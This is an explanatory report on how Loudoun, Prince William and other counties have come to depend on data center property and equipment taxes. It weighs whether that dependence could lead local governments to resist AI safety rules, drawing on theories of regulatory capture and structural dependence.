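# Local Tax Dependence on AI Data Centers and Resistance to AI Safety Rules

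## Who taxes data centers and who regulates AI

Companies develop and run artificial intelligence in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. The county, city or town where a data center is located taxes it, and in a few American counties this tax now pays for a good part of the schools and other services. One worry is that a local government that depends on this revenue might resist rules meant to make AI safer if it expects them to slow the construction of data centers or empty existing ones.

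Loudoun County, Virginia, west of Washington, is close to the situation people worry about. It has more than 250 data centers, which bring in over a billion dollars a year, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. In July 2026 Juli Briskman, a member of the county's elected Board of Supervisors, asked the board to stop considering new data center applications while the county reviewed its data center standards. She said in States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center* (2026) that the revenue had let the county "fully fund our schools", but that the county had also "become fiscally over reliant on data centers".

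The board approved the pause on November 17, 2026, with seven supervisors in favor, one against and one abstaining, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of the meeting. A speaker for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned the supervisors that an abrupt change would lead to lawsuits and upset investment plans. Cornfield (2026) reports a one-year pause in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, while Yurrita (2026) reports a ten-month pause in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*. Both are right, because the board backdated the start of the one-year pause to September 15.

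Loudoun's residents complained about noise, utility bills and lost land, not about dangers from AI itself. An AI safety rule is a law meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, such as a duty to disclose risks, approval before release, or a limit on computing power. If such a rule also slowed investment, the county would lose revenue while most of the benefit went to people who live elsewhere. A county board would find that harder to support than relief for residents living next to a noisy data center.

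### A costly building with few workers

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) defines a data center as computer hardware and everything needed to run it: power supply, cooling, network connections, backup systems and security. The basic unit is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Operators stack servers in racks, which use 70 to 90 percent of the electricity. Most of the rest goes to cooling them. If the grid fails, batteries take over, and after a few minutes diesel generators start.

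Operators rarely publish how much computing their sites can do, so people in the field measure size by electric power. One megawatt can power about 1,000 American households. In 2023 a typical new data center drew about 20 megawatts, by Pilz and Heim's estimate, and could hold about 16,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then in demand for AI. The building and its supporting systems cost $100 million to $200 million, not including the computers.

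AI has made data centers larger. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips working on one job over very fast connections, and offering the finished model to millions of users takes the same kind of machinery. This favors very large sites, which need land and power that are easier to find away from big cities. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) describes a new class of "hyperscale" facilities designed for generative AI and cloud computing. One such facility can require billions of dollars of investment and as much power as a mid-sized city, according to NACo's *Counties face tax structure question on data centers* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre project, more than twice the size of Manhattan.

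A finished data center needs technicians and guards but employs few people. Jordan and Stoll (2025), in *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers*, found that host communities get more construction contracts but limited long-term jobs. A Brookings Institution report cited by The Regulatory Review is slightly more positive. It found that some data centers create lasting jobs because they need continual support from local contractors, while others mainly provide temporary construction work.

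A data center benefits its host community (the county, city or town where it stands) mostly through the taxes it pays, so a county that collected little tax from one would have little reason to want it. A car factory worth as much would also pay wages to a large workforce, and those workers would buy houses and shop in town.

### What operators pay, and which government gets it

Data centers pay local governments property tax on their land and buildings. Where state law permits, they also pay a yearly local property tax on their servers and other computer equipment. This equipment tax usually raises far more money. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) lists Loudoun County's rates as $0.805 per $100 of assessed value for real estate and $4.15 per $100 for data center equipment. If the county assesses a building at $150 million and its equipment at $500 million, the building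 yields about $1.2 million a year and the equipment about $20.8 million.

Servers lose value quickly, and the tax on them falls as they age. Local assessors use an assessment schedule, a table that sets the percentage of equipment's purchase price that is taxable at each age. An operator that stayed in the county but stopped buying new machines would therefore pay less equipment tax every year. NACo counts "continuous equipment reinvestment" among the attractions of data centers for counties, but this also means that a county with an equipment tax relies on companies repeatedly deciding to buy new machines.

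Whether a county can collect this tax depends on where it is. The Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?*, written for a Texas county weighing a proposed campus, found that local revenue varies widely with state tax structures, tax abatements for companies, and whether local governments tax the servers as well as the buildings. Virginia lets its counties tax the servers. In Maryland, each county decides whether to exempt them. The Maryland counties' association testified in February 2026 against a bill that would have removed that choice, according to Conduit Street's *Counties Urge Local Say on Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026).

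The money doesn't automatically reach schools either. Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, divides county revenue between the school system and county departments by agreement. When the county moved to raise its equipment tax rate from $4.15 to $4.50, one supervisor objected that the schools were not getting the increase, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. board could remove $31M from county schools’ budget*.

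Some operators make payments in lieu of taxes. The government waives part or all of the property tax, and the operator agrees to pay a set amount, normally to the local governments that gave up the tax. AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* warns local officials that these agreements bring in significantly less than full taxation would. For example, an Indiana bill would have data centers pay their host municipalities 1 percent of the taxes forgone each year, according to McWard (2026), in *VT Data Center Overview*, a briefing for Vermont legislators. Under that bill, an operator that saved $10 million would owe the town $100,000.

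Sales tax, by contrast, is charged once, at purchase, and goes mainly to the state. Many states waive it for data centers, including Virginia, which exempts their computer equipment and software. In one recent fiscal year, data centers bought over $33 billion worth of equipment under Virginia's exemption and saved $1.9 billion, according to state figures in WTVR's *Virginia debates data center tax exemption* (2026).

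A server in Loudoun can bring the county tax revenue every year even though the state collected no sales tax when it was bought. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia fiscal policy group, points out that the local revenue does not replace what the state gives up. The county and the state can therefore end up on opposite sides of the exemption. SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* reports that when Virginia's Senate tried to repeal it in 2026, Loudoun's economic development director, Buddy Rizer, urged lawmakers to keep the state's promise to the industry.

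The legislature kept the exemption and instead taxed the electricity that data centers use at an additional 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. A site drawing a steady 100 megawatts would owe about $9.6 million a year. That is small compared with the equipment tax in Loudoun, but it gives the state government its own reason to want data centers to keep running.

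West Virginia has gone further in moving the revenue away from the places that host data centers. According to the West Virginia Treasury, a formula divides new property tax revenue from certified "High Impact Data Centers" among county governments around the state, an economic grant fund, an electric grid fund and a fund for cutting the personal income tax. The state government and counties without data centers could therefore come to depend on this revenue too.

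### Who decides what

Counties and cities have their strongest power over land, because zoning lets them decide what an owner may build and who has to approve it. For years Loudoun County treated data centers in many districts as a "by-right" use, which meant that county staff approved any project that met the written standards. In March 2025 the board voted 7 to 2 to make them a special exception. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* explains that a special exception requires staff review and public hearings before both the Planning Commission and the Board of Supervisors. The elected supervisors now have to take a position publicly on each project.

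Counties get this power from their states. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) notes that Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state grants them, while Maryland's counties have broader home-rule authority. Virginia currently leaves data center siting to its localities. Other states have taken over the decision. West Virginia's legislature prohibited counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a temporary statewide moratorium on building new ones.

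Counties have no similar power over the companies that develop AI models. States have passed most of the country's AI laws so far, and Congress can override them with federal law, which is called preemption. The Trump Administration asked Congress for preemption in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence.

A December 2025 executive order behind that framework proposed exempting state data center laws from the override. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this protection narrow, according to The Regulatory Review. The order also directs federal agencies to identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and that provision makes no exception for data center laws.

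The order thus treats model rules and facility rules differently. A model rule applies to the developer of an AI system, wherever its servers are. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A facility rule applies to a data center or its equipment. In the summer of 2026, for example, Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month moratorium on permits for data centers that need at least 25 megawatts (S&P Global, 2026).

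If a developer moved its computing from Maryland to Ohio, it would escape Montgomery County's moratorium, which is a facility rule, but California's law, which is a model rule, would still apply. The moratorium would also stop a large enough data center that stored bank records and ran no AI. Limits on computing power can be model rules, such as a cap on how much computing a developer may use to train one model, or facility rules, such as a cap on the megawatts a building may draw.

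Counties can write rules for data center facilities where the state allows it, but they can only try to persuade the people who write rules for AI models. They can do this through the state legislators their residents elect, the county associations that testify at hearings, and officials such as Rizer who speak up when a bill affects the local budget.

### The four premises

The claim that tax dependence makes governments resist AI safety rules needs four things to be true.

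1. Some governments depend on data center revenue. Fiscal dependence here means a reliance on one source of revenue that a government could not lose without raising other taxes or cutting services. A large share of the budget is not quite enough to establish it. If the main host counties had put the money into reserves or one-time projects, and could lose it without much pain, the premise would be false.

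2. Dependent governments protect the source. This would be wrong if they restricted data centers, and the companies behind them, as readily as similar places that collect little from the industry. The comparison needs some care, because a pause on new buildings leaves the tax on existing ones in place. A county could freeze growth and still fight hard against anything that threatened the servers it already taxes.

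3. AI safety rules threaten the revenue. The premise fails for any rule that leaves companies buying and running as many servers as before, in the same places. A building freeze affects the local tax base directly. A duty to publish risk assessments could do so only in a roundabout way: it would have to burden developers enough that they bought less computing, and the reduction would have to land in the county in question.

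4. Dependent governments have a say in those rules. Evidence against this would be that the legislatures that write the rules do not need the revenue themselves and pay no particular attention to the governments that do. A federal law that took model rules away from the states would also weaken the premise, unless members of Congress from data center districts carried the same interest to Washington.

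The argument fails if any one of these is false, or if they are true of different governments with no connection between them. A county may depend heavily on the equipment tax but have no vote on rules for AI models, while its state writes those rules but collects comparatively little from the industry because it has waived the sales tax. The county's dependence can then affect AI policy only if the county can influence the state's decisions.

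## What it means to depend on data center revenue

A single percentage of the budget can't show how dependent a county is on data centers. Four measures together give a better idea:

- Share of revenue: how much of the county's income comes from data centers.
- Share of growth: how much of each year's increase comes from them. Salaries and school costs rise every year, so a county can come to rely on the increase as well as on the total.
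- Ease of replacement: how far other taxes would have to rise to bring in the same money.
- Commitments: what the county has already promised on the strength of the revenue, such as lower tax rates, new staff or projects it might otherwise have borrowed for.

### Shares of what?

Published figures for data centers' share of Loudoun County's revenue range from 38 to 69 percent, but they are not all shares of the same total. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer 2025) puts data centers at 38 percent of the general fund, which pays for most county services. Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue* gives about 40 percent. Loudoun Coalition gives 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of new tax revenue for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in July 2026.

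These figures are compatible because a general fund includes fees and state and federal money as well as local taxes. If data centers pay 40 percent of Loudoun's general fund and 45 percent of its local taxes, local taxes must make up about 89 percent of the fund. With the older figure of 38 percent, they would make up 84 percent. In neighboring Prince William County, the share is 86 percent, so either share is plausible for Loudoun.

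The 69 percent refers only to the increase over the previous year. Loudoun Coalition also reports that data center taxes are rising by 14 percent. Its three figures imply that all other local taxes are growing by about 5 percent, and that the data center share of local taxes was about 43 percent a year earlier. Loudoun's dependence was therefore still increasing by about two percentage points a year when the board adopted this budget.

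Loudoun estimated about $895 million of data center revenue for fiscal 2025, according to WTOP's *Prince William County's data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*. For fiscal 2026, the county must have expected a little less than $1.28 billion, based on the size of a reserve fund that is supposed to hold 10 percent of a year's data center taxes. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports that a planned contribution would bring the fund to $127.7 million, slightly more than the target.

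Prince William publishes enough detail to check its share directly. Its proposed budget for fiscal 2027 projected about $550 million from data centers, or 28 percent of general revenue, according to Planetizen. General revenue in the adopted budget is $1.949 billion, according to Prince William County's *Revenues*, so 28 percent is right. The same $550 million looks larger or smaller against the county's other totals:

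| Compared with | Total, fiscal 2027 | Data center share |
|---|---|---|
| Local taxes | $1.905 billion | 29% |
| General revenue | $1.949 billion | 28% |
| General fund | $2.219 billion | 25% |
| All county revenue, including state aid for schools | $4.133 billion | 13% |

The fairest way to compare the two counties is by the share of general fund revenue that comes from data centers, which is about 40 percent in Loudoun and about 25 percent in Prince William. The 13 percent in the last row is accurate but not very informative, because over a fifth of the total used to calculate it is state money for schools, which the county can't spend on police or firefighters.

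Prince William County quickly became dependent on data center revenue. Data centers paid the county $6.5 million in 2012, according to the county's *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2024), and $465.9 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). The 2025 amount was about 27 percent of the general revenue the county had budgeted for the matching fiscal year. These figures are all gross, so a full account of what the county would lose should subtract what it spends because of the industry. PFM's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), a consultants' study for the county, examined that spending.

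### Where the growth comes from

Data centers' share of revenue growth matters because a county whose data center revenue stayed flat would still have to find money for next year's pay raises. In Loudoun, data centers supply 69 percent of new tax revenue.

Prince William County's general revenue rises by $216.4 million in the fiscal 2027 budget. The tax on business equipment supplies $116.7 million of that increase, or 54 percent, and data centers paid 87 percent of this tax in 2025. Roughly half of the $116.7 million corrects a forecast that was too low, because the county budgeted $218 million from the tax in fiscal 2026 and took in about $277 million. The increase therefore overstates how fast the industry is growing.

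Some of the growth has also come from higher tax rates. Prince William taxed computer equipment at $1.25 per $100 of assessed value until 2019 and has raised the rate every year since, to $4.50 for 2026. When the rate went from $2.15 to $3.70 in 2024, revenue from data centers' computers rose by $57.5 million, of which the county attributes $51.9 million to the higher rate. In 2025, the higher rate accounted for about $24 million of a $94 million increase. A county can keep increasing revenue this way only as long as it is willing to raise the rate and operators are willing to pay it.

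Officials in both counties expect growth in this tax to slow. Prince William County forecasts that business equipment revenue will rise 2 to 4 percent a year from fiscal 2028 to 2031, after jumping 54 percent in the current budget. Loudoun County predicts on its revenue page that growth in the equipment tax will level off in the next five to ten years, according to Planetizen. If spending kept growing at its recent pace, both counties would have a budget gap even without losing any data centers.

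A county can depend on revenue growth that hasn't arrived yet. Stafford County, Virginia, expects its general fund to grow by $163.6 million over five years, with 45 percent of that, about $74.2 million, coming from data centers, according to FXBG Advance's *A First Look at Potential Fiscal Impact of Data Centers*. It also expects school costs to rise by $89.2 million. A county spokesperson cautioned that the data center money would arrive only "if this comes to fruition". Stafford might already find it hard to turn data centers away, because it would then need another way to pay for the schools.

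### Why revenue from servers shrinks

The assessment schedule determines how fast the equipment tax falls as servers age. DMA, a tax consultancy, published Loudoun's current schedule and the one it used before 2026. The table applies both schedules to a single $1 billion server purchase, taxed at the county's rate of $4.15 per $100. The example is illustrative, since real operators buy new equipment every year and the county can change its rate.

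| Year after purchase | Taxable share before 2026 | Tax | Taxable share from 2026 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20.75 million | 60% | $24.90 million |
| 2 | 40% | $16.60 million | 45% | $18.68 million |
| 3 | 30% | $12.45 million | 30% | $12.45 million |
| 4 | 20% | $8.30 million | 15% | $6.23 million |
| 5 | 10% | $4.15 million | 10% | $4.15 million |

Under the old schedule, the county taxed half the purchase price, or $500 million, in the first year, which yielded $20.75 million at a rate of 4.15 percent. By the fifth year it taxed $100 million, and the revenue had fallen by 80 percent. The new schedule adds a further step for older equipment, taxing 5 percent of the purchase price, which would bring in about $2.1 million a year.

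The new schedule raises $66.4 million over the first five years, compared with $62.25 million under the old one, and more of it comes early. Loudoun's revenue therefore rises more when servers are bought and falls more as they age. Robert Wertz, the county's commissioner of the revenue, made the change after consultants compared the old percentages with market values, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. Virginia law requires assessments to follow fair market value, so the county can't adopt a slower depreciation schedule just to protect its budget.

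The original $1 billion of servers would yield about $6.2 million less in the second year. For the county to keep collecting $24.9 million, operators would have to buy another $250 million of servers within a year.

Revenue also depends on how long operators keep their servers. Prince William County reports that the usual life of a server has grown from three or four years to five or six, and regards this as good for stability because fewer servers are replaced at once. Longer use may reduce year-to-year swings in revenue, but it also lowers the average. If an operator has servers that cost $1 billion, replaces them a few at a time, and keeps each for four years, Loudoun's new schedule taxes 37.5 percent of the total cost on average and raises about $15.6 million a year. If each server lasts six years, the schedule taxes 27.5 percent and raises about $11.4 million. The county would lose over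 a quarter of the revenue even if no servers left.

AI might have the opposite effect. According to Prince William County, operators replace AI chips sooner than the servers around them because new chips offer large gains in performance and energy efficiency. If AI chips make up a growing share of the equipment, the tax base will stay newer and more valuable, but the county will also depend more on companies continuing to upgrade the chips.

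Data centers in Prince William reported equipment that had cost $21.1 billion, but its value in 2025 had already depreciated to $5.9 billion, or 28% of that cost. Buildings and land give the county some protection because their value doesn't follow the depreciation schedule for servers. Taxes on them brought in $221.8 million in 2025, slightly more than the $218.1 million from computers.

Some of that real estate has no data center on it yet. In 2025, Prince William had 4,012 acres of vacant or nearly vacant data center land, assessed at $5.2 billion, or nearly a quarter of the value of all its data center real estate. At the tax rate then in force, $0.906 per $100 of assessed value, the owners would owe about $47 million a year. The land is worth that much because buyers expect to put data centers on it. A county that stopped approving them could therefore lose some revenue it already collects,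 even if every existing data center stayed.

### Forecasts that missed

Counties have to set their budgets before they know how much equipment operators will install. In *Loudoun's Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*, Bacon describes a year around the pandemic when Loudoun expected data centers to support $11.2 billion in taxable assets. They supported $10.1 billion, and the county collected $60 million less than planned. Officials weren't sure whether the pandemic had delayed purchases or the industry had changed. Rizer pointed out that the big cloud companies build ahead of demand and can afford to leave a building partly empty until they need the space.

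Loudoun could absorb that shortfall, which was less than 3 percent of the general fund, but it had far less data center revenue then. If the county expected $1.28 billion from data centers and received 10 percent less, it would be short $128 million, more than the $105 million increase it gave its schools in fiscal 2027.

DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reports that Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year, when problems with the electric grid slowed equipment upgrades, then forecast more cautiously and underestimated it the next year. Prince William made a proportionally larger error in fiscal 2026, when it collected about 27 percent more from business equipment than it had budgeted.

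A windfall can increase a county's dependence on data center revenue. When revenue exceeds the forecast, the county gets many requests for the extra money. If it uses the money for salaries or a permanent tax cut, next year's budget will need the same amount again.

### What the counties have promised

Loudoun has used much of its data center revenue to lower taxes on homes. The county's real estate tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. Rizer calculates that this saves the owner of an average home, assessed at $735,800, about $3,531 a year.

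That figure compares the present tax bill with what the same house would owe at the 2012 rate. Rising house values would have let the county lower its rate somewhat even without data centers, so only part of the saving comes from the industry. Bills can also rise without a rate increase. The board left the rate unchanged in fiscal 2027, but the average homeowner's bill was still expected to rise by about $141 because of higher property values, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*.

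The same budget lowered the tax rate on vehicles, gave the schools their extra $105 million and set aside $28.5 million for employee pay. It also added 188 positions according to Blue Ridge Leader, or 234 according to Loudoun Coalition. These costs recur every year. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the county board, said in November 2026 that the county had kept taxes low and done what it had done largely "because of data centers".

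Loudoun could more easily do without the data center taxes it spends on construction than those it spends on daily operations. Its latest six-year plan for roads, schools and other construction costs about $475 million more than the plan of two years earlier. Local taxes cover $347 million of the increase, and borrowing covers $64 million. Loudoun Coalition describes this as using "excess" data center taxes in place of new debt. If revenue fell, the county could postpone a road or borrow to build it, but to cover the same loss in its operating budget, it would have to lay off employees such as deputies or raise taxes.

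Prince William has recently committed more of its data center revenue. The fiscal 2027 budget that raised the tax rate on computer equipment also cut the real estate tax rate from $0.906 to $0.865. Each cent of the real estate rate brings in about $12.6 million, so the cut costs the county about $51 million a year. Earlier in 2026, the county also cut its tax on restaurant meals from 4 to 3 percent. The county sent the schools $1.1 billion, an increase of 12.5 percent, and funded 85 positions in fire and rescue, police, the sheriff's office and the prosecutor's office, according to Planetizen. In effect, the board shifted part of the cost of government from households to data centers while adding permanent staff.

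One supervisor, Yesli Vega, complained that the county had spent "every penny" of $550 million in new revenue. That figure is the total the county expected from data centers, while its general revenue rose by only $216.4 million. But whether the county saves the money does matter, because it would be much less dependent if it had put a large part aside.

### How hard it would be to replace

Prince William's budget can be used to estimate how losing data center revenue would affect homeowners. Each cent on the county's real estate tax rate raises $12.6 million. If the county lost the $218.1 million that data centers paid in tax on their computers in 2025, it would have to raise the rate by about 17 cents to replace the money, from $0.865 to roughly $1.04 per $100 of assessed value. The owner of a house assessed at $500,000 would pay about $870 more a year. This is probably an underestimate,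 because a data center without computers would be worth less and so would also pay less real estate tax.

Prince William couldn't close the gap by raising its smaller taxes. The county expects $229.3 million in fiscal 2027 from its sales, meals, hotel, cigarette, business license and other local taxes combined, so even doubling that revenue would replace less than half of the $550 million.

Other businesses could not easily replace data centers in the tax base. According to Rizer, data centers in Loudoun have an assessed value of $858 per square foot, compared with $258 for general commercial property, the next highest use, and $182 for offices. The county would need more than three times as much general commercial space to get the same assessed value, before counting the tax on servers. Homes made up 81 percent of the tax base in 2007, but by 2024 homes and businesses had nearly equal shares.

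So the burden of replacing the revenue would fall mainly on homeowners, and replacement depends partly on what they would accept. In Marketplace's *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?* (2026), Megan Bourke, Loudoun's budget director, described the choice as raising revenue or cutting expenditures. One retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property taxes to stop data centers. Her limit is less than half of the saving that Rizer attributes to the lower tax rate, and there is no reason to think that one person at an open house is typical. If most residents were willing to pay that much, though, Loudoun could replace a good deal of the revenue.

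Loudoun can be a very safe borrower and still depend on data centers, because a bond rating measures only how likely lenders are to be repaid. Bacon noted at the time of the $60 million shortfall that the county had a AAA bond rating, the highest grade, and a healthy real estate tax base to fall back on. Its debt also remains well within its own limits. But a rich county can repay its lenders by taxing homes more heavily and spending less on services, and those are the consequences that define fiscal dependence.

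By these measures, Loudoun clearly depends on data center revenue. Prince William does too, although the revenue makes up a smaller share of its budget. Both counties could survive losing it, but only with a large tax increase or cuts to services that residents would notice.

### Few jobs to lose

A county can also depend on an industry for jobs, but data centers have too few permanent employees to create much dependence of that kind. Virginia agreed to extend Amazon's sales tax exemption by five years if the company invested at least $35 billion in new data centers and created at least 1,000 full-time, high-wage jobs, according to SWVA Today. At those minimums, the deal would create one job for every $35 million invested. Amazon could hire more people than the deal requires, but the state evidently didn't expect an investment of that size to employ tens of thousands.

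Construction provides more work while it lasts. Developers in Prince William County finished ten large data center buildings in 2025 and had 17 more under construction, with a planned capacity of about 563 megawatts. Electricians and builders on these sites have a direct interest in the next approval, because their work there ends when the building is finished. They depend on continued growth, whereas the county's revenue also depends on finished buildings staying full of new equipment.

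Dependence on tax revenue changes who would object to a loss of data centers. A Loudoun homeowner may not know how much their tax bill depends on data centers until the county raises the rate, whereas an autoworker knows that a plant closure will eliminate jobs. The officials who write the budget see the connection most clearly, so a county's dependence is likely to show first in what they do and say.

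## How fiscal dependence differs from regulatory capture

When officials side with an industry, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. Structural dependence is another possible explanation. A government that needs an industry's investment tends to favor that industry, even if nobody lobbies. For example, a county budget director may worry about losing data center revenue without ever having met a lobbyist. A ban on gifts to officials could reduce capture, but the county would still need the money.

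### How an industry can buy regulation

The best-known account of capture comes from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers have linked it with his article ever since.

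Stigler described regulation as a trade. Governments, unlike companies, can compel people to do things. An industry may want to use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken rival products or fix prices. Politicians need votes and resources, which the industry can supply through campaign contributions, help with fundraising, and efforts to win over voters. Each voter loses so little that voters rarely stop the trade. If a rule costs a household five dollars a year, learning about it isn't worth the household's time.

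One of his tests used states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of freight if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so concern for the highways probably explains part of the pattern.

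*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the research that followed, including several other ways to influence regulators, such as "revolving doors" between government and industry jobs, lobbying that supplies information, and coercive pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* cites Dal Bó for a broad definition of capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that should be supervising them.

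Under a definition that broad, a great deal of ordinary lobbying could count as capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

1. say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that others could show the account to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's;
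3. show that the industry intended this change, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Claims of capture often lack evidence of intent and cause. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the railroad regulator to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, similarly criticize researchers who infer that business had influence because it liked the outcome.

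The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That can work for an agency with a clear legal mandate, but it doesn't help much when a legislature is still deciding whether to pass a law, as Congress is with AI safety.

Counties don't fit the definition of regulatory capture very well, because they don't regulate AI models. A county board could be captured in its zoning decisions, but if it lobbied the state legislature against an AI safety bill, it would be acting as an interest group.

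### Why officials may favor an industry without being asked

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described a kind of influence that companies don't have to buy. In a market economy, companies decide whether to build, hire and invest. The government can't order them to, but voters blame it when jobs disappear, so it offers inducements. Lindblom called the result the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes his argument that an official who understands the situation will grant business this position without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured".

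Lindblom had earlier been a leading pluralist who saw American policy as the product of competition among many groups. Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, describes how Lindblom and his colleague Robert Dahl revised that view. By 1976 they were writing that businessmen's political role differed in kind from that of any interest group.

Lindblom thought political money mattered. A 1978 review of his book in The New York Review of Books treats that money separately from the favors that business can extract because governments need its investment. Structural dependence explains those favors, while campaign money belongs to Stigler's account.

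Lindblom's argument was about national governments, which worry most about employment and growth. Data centers employ few people, so in Loudoun the same reasoning applies mainly to taxes. A supervisor who expects a rule to reduce server purchases can work out that homeowners would have to pay more or accept fewer services. A county is also more exposed than a national government to an exit threat, a firm's stated or implied threat to invest elsewhere. *Federalism and Class Struggle* (2023) argues that this threat is more credible when many states and localities are anxious for investment.

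Blokland's main example is Tesla's factory in Brandenburg, a German state known mostly for unemployment and emigration. The project required drawing up new zoning plans, clearing a 300-hectare forest and moving a train station. State leaders supported it enthusiastically, and the economics minister posted aerial photographs of the site. Tesla still had to wait for environmental tests, public consultation and appeals by local groups. It had planned to start production in July 2021, but the factory opened in March 2022. The state government badly wanted the investment but did not, or could not, set aside the permit process.

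### Taxes that don't deter investment

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model and concluded that, in a static sense, governments that rely on private investment do not always have to give investors what they want. In their model, once the right taxes and transfers are in place, companies keep investing under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners, so a government can take much of the profit.

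A tax can take a large share of profits without making investment less attractive. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a project that will return $120 million. The government taxes profits at 40 percent but lets the company deduct the whole cost of the project from its other profits right away. The deduction saves the company $40 million in tax, so the project costs it $60 million. After paying 40 percent tax on the $120 million, it keeps $72 million. The company earns 20 percent on its $60 million, the same return it would earn without the tax.

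The equipment tax on servers is different because an operator owes it whether or not the servers make a profit, and buying more servers increases the bill. Under Dillon's Rule, Virginia counties also can't create a better tax on their own. So although the model shows that governments in general have more freedom than Lindblom's argument might suggest, a county has less of it than a national government.

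Przeworski and Wallerstein also found that governments may be dependent in a dynamic sense, because some policies that wouldn't reduce investment once in force do reduce it while companies wait for them. Their model concerns the redistribution of income, but a proposed AI safety law could plausibly have a similar effect if developers put off buying computers until they knew what it would require.

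A county that taxes equipment would lose revenue from even a short delay in purchases. If operators put off buying $1 billion of servers for a year, Loudoun's budget for that year would be $24.9 million short, even if the law that caused the delay turned out to be harmless.

Building restrictions might encourage construction, because developers who expect a freeze have a reason to apply early. In August 2026 the city council of Marietta, Georgia, approved a data center despite its own six-month moratorium, according to the Salon opinion piece *“Local control” of data centers is a Big Tech con*. Council members said the moratorium didn't apply because the developer had submitted the proposal before it began.

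### Telling the two apart

Most cases of capture can be distinguished from structural dependence by asking whether the policy would change if the industry stopped all its lobbying and gifts. If it would, the industry's actions are shaping the policy, and capture is possible. Otherwise, dependence is a better explanation, but officials may also believe that data centers are a good use of land or that AI safety laws are a bad idea. It therefore also helps to ask whether the policy would change if the county could get the same revenue from somewhere else.

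The two explanations also lead to different expectations about how a county will treat the industry:

| | If lobbying and gifts drive policy | If the need for revenue drives policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and gifts stop | Policy changes | Policy stays the same |
| Other revenue replaces data center taxes | Policy stays the same | Policy changes |
| Tax rates on data centers | Stay low | Rise as far as the county thinks investment allows |
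| Competing companies | Established companies get protection | Any company that buys servers is welcome |

Prince William County's tax rates look much more like dependence than capture. The county has more than tripled its rate on computer equipment since 2019 and recently cut the rate on homes. An industry that controlled the board would be unlikely to choose this, but a board that needed the revenue might well do it if it expected operators to keep buying servers. The industry could still have influenced zoning, which can't be judged from tax rates.

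Captured regulators and tax-dependent governments treat competitors differently, and this matters for AI laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses Stigler's work to argue against AI-specific laws, partly because companies like Google and Facebook are likely to entrench themselves by shaping the rules meant to constrain them. A large developer might therefore support a strict law that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. A county that taxes servers would gain from that law only if it brought more servers to the county.

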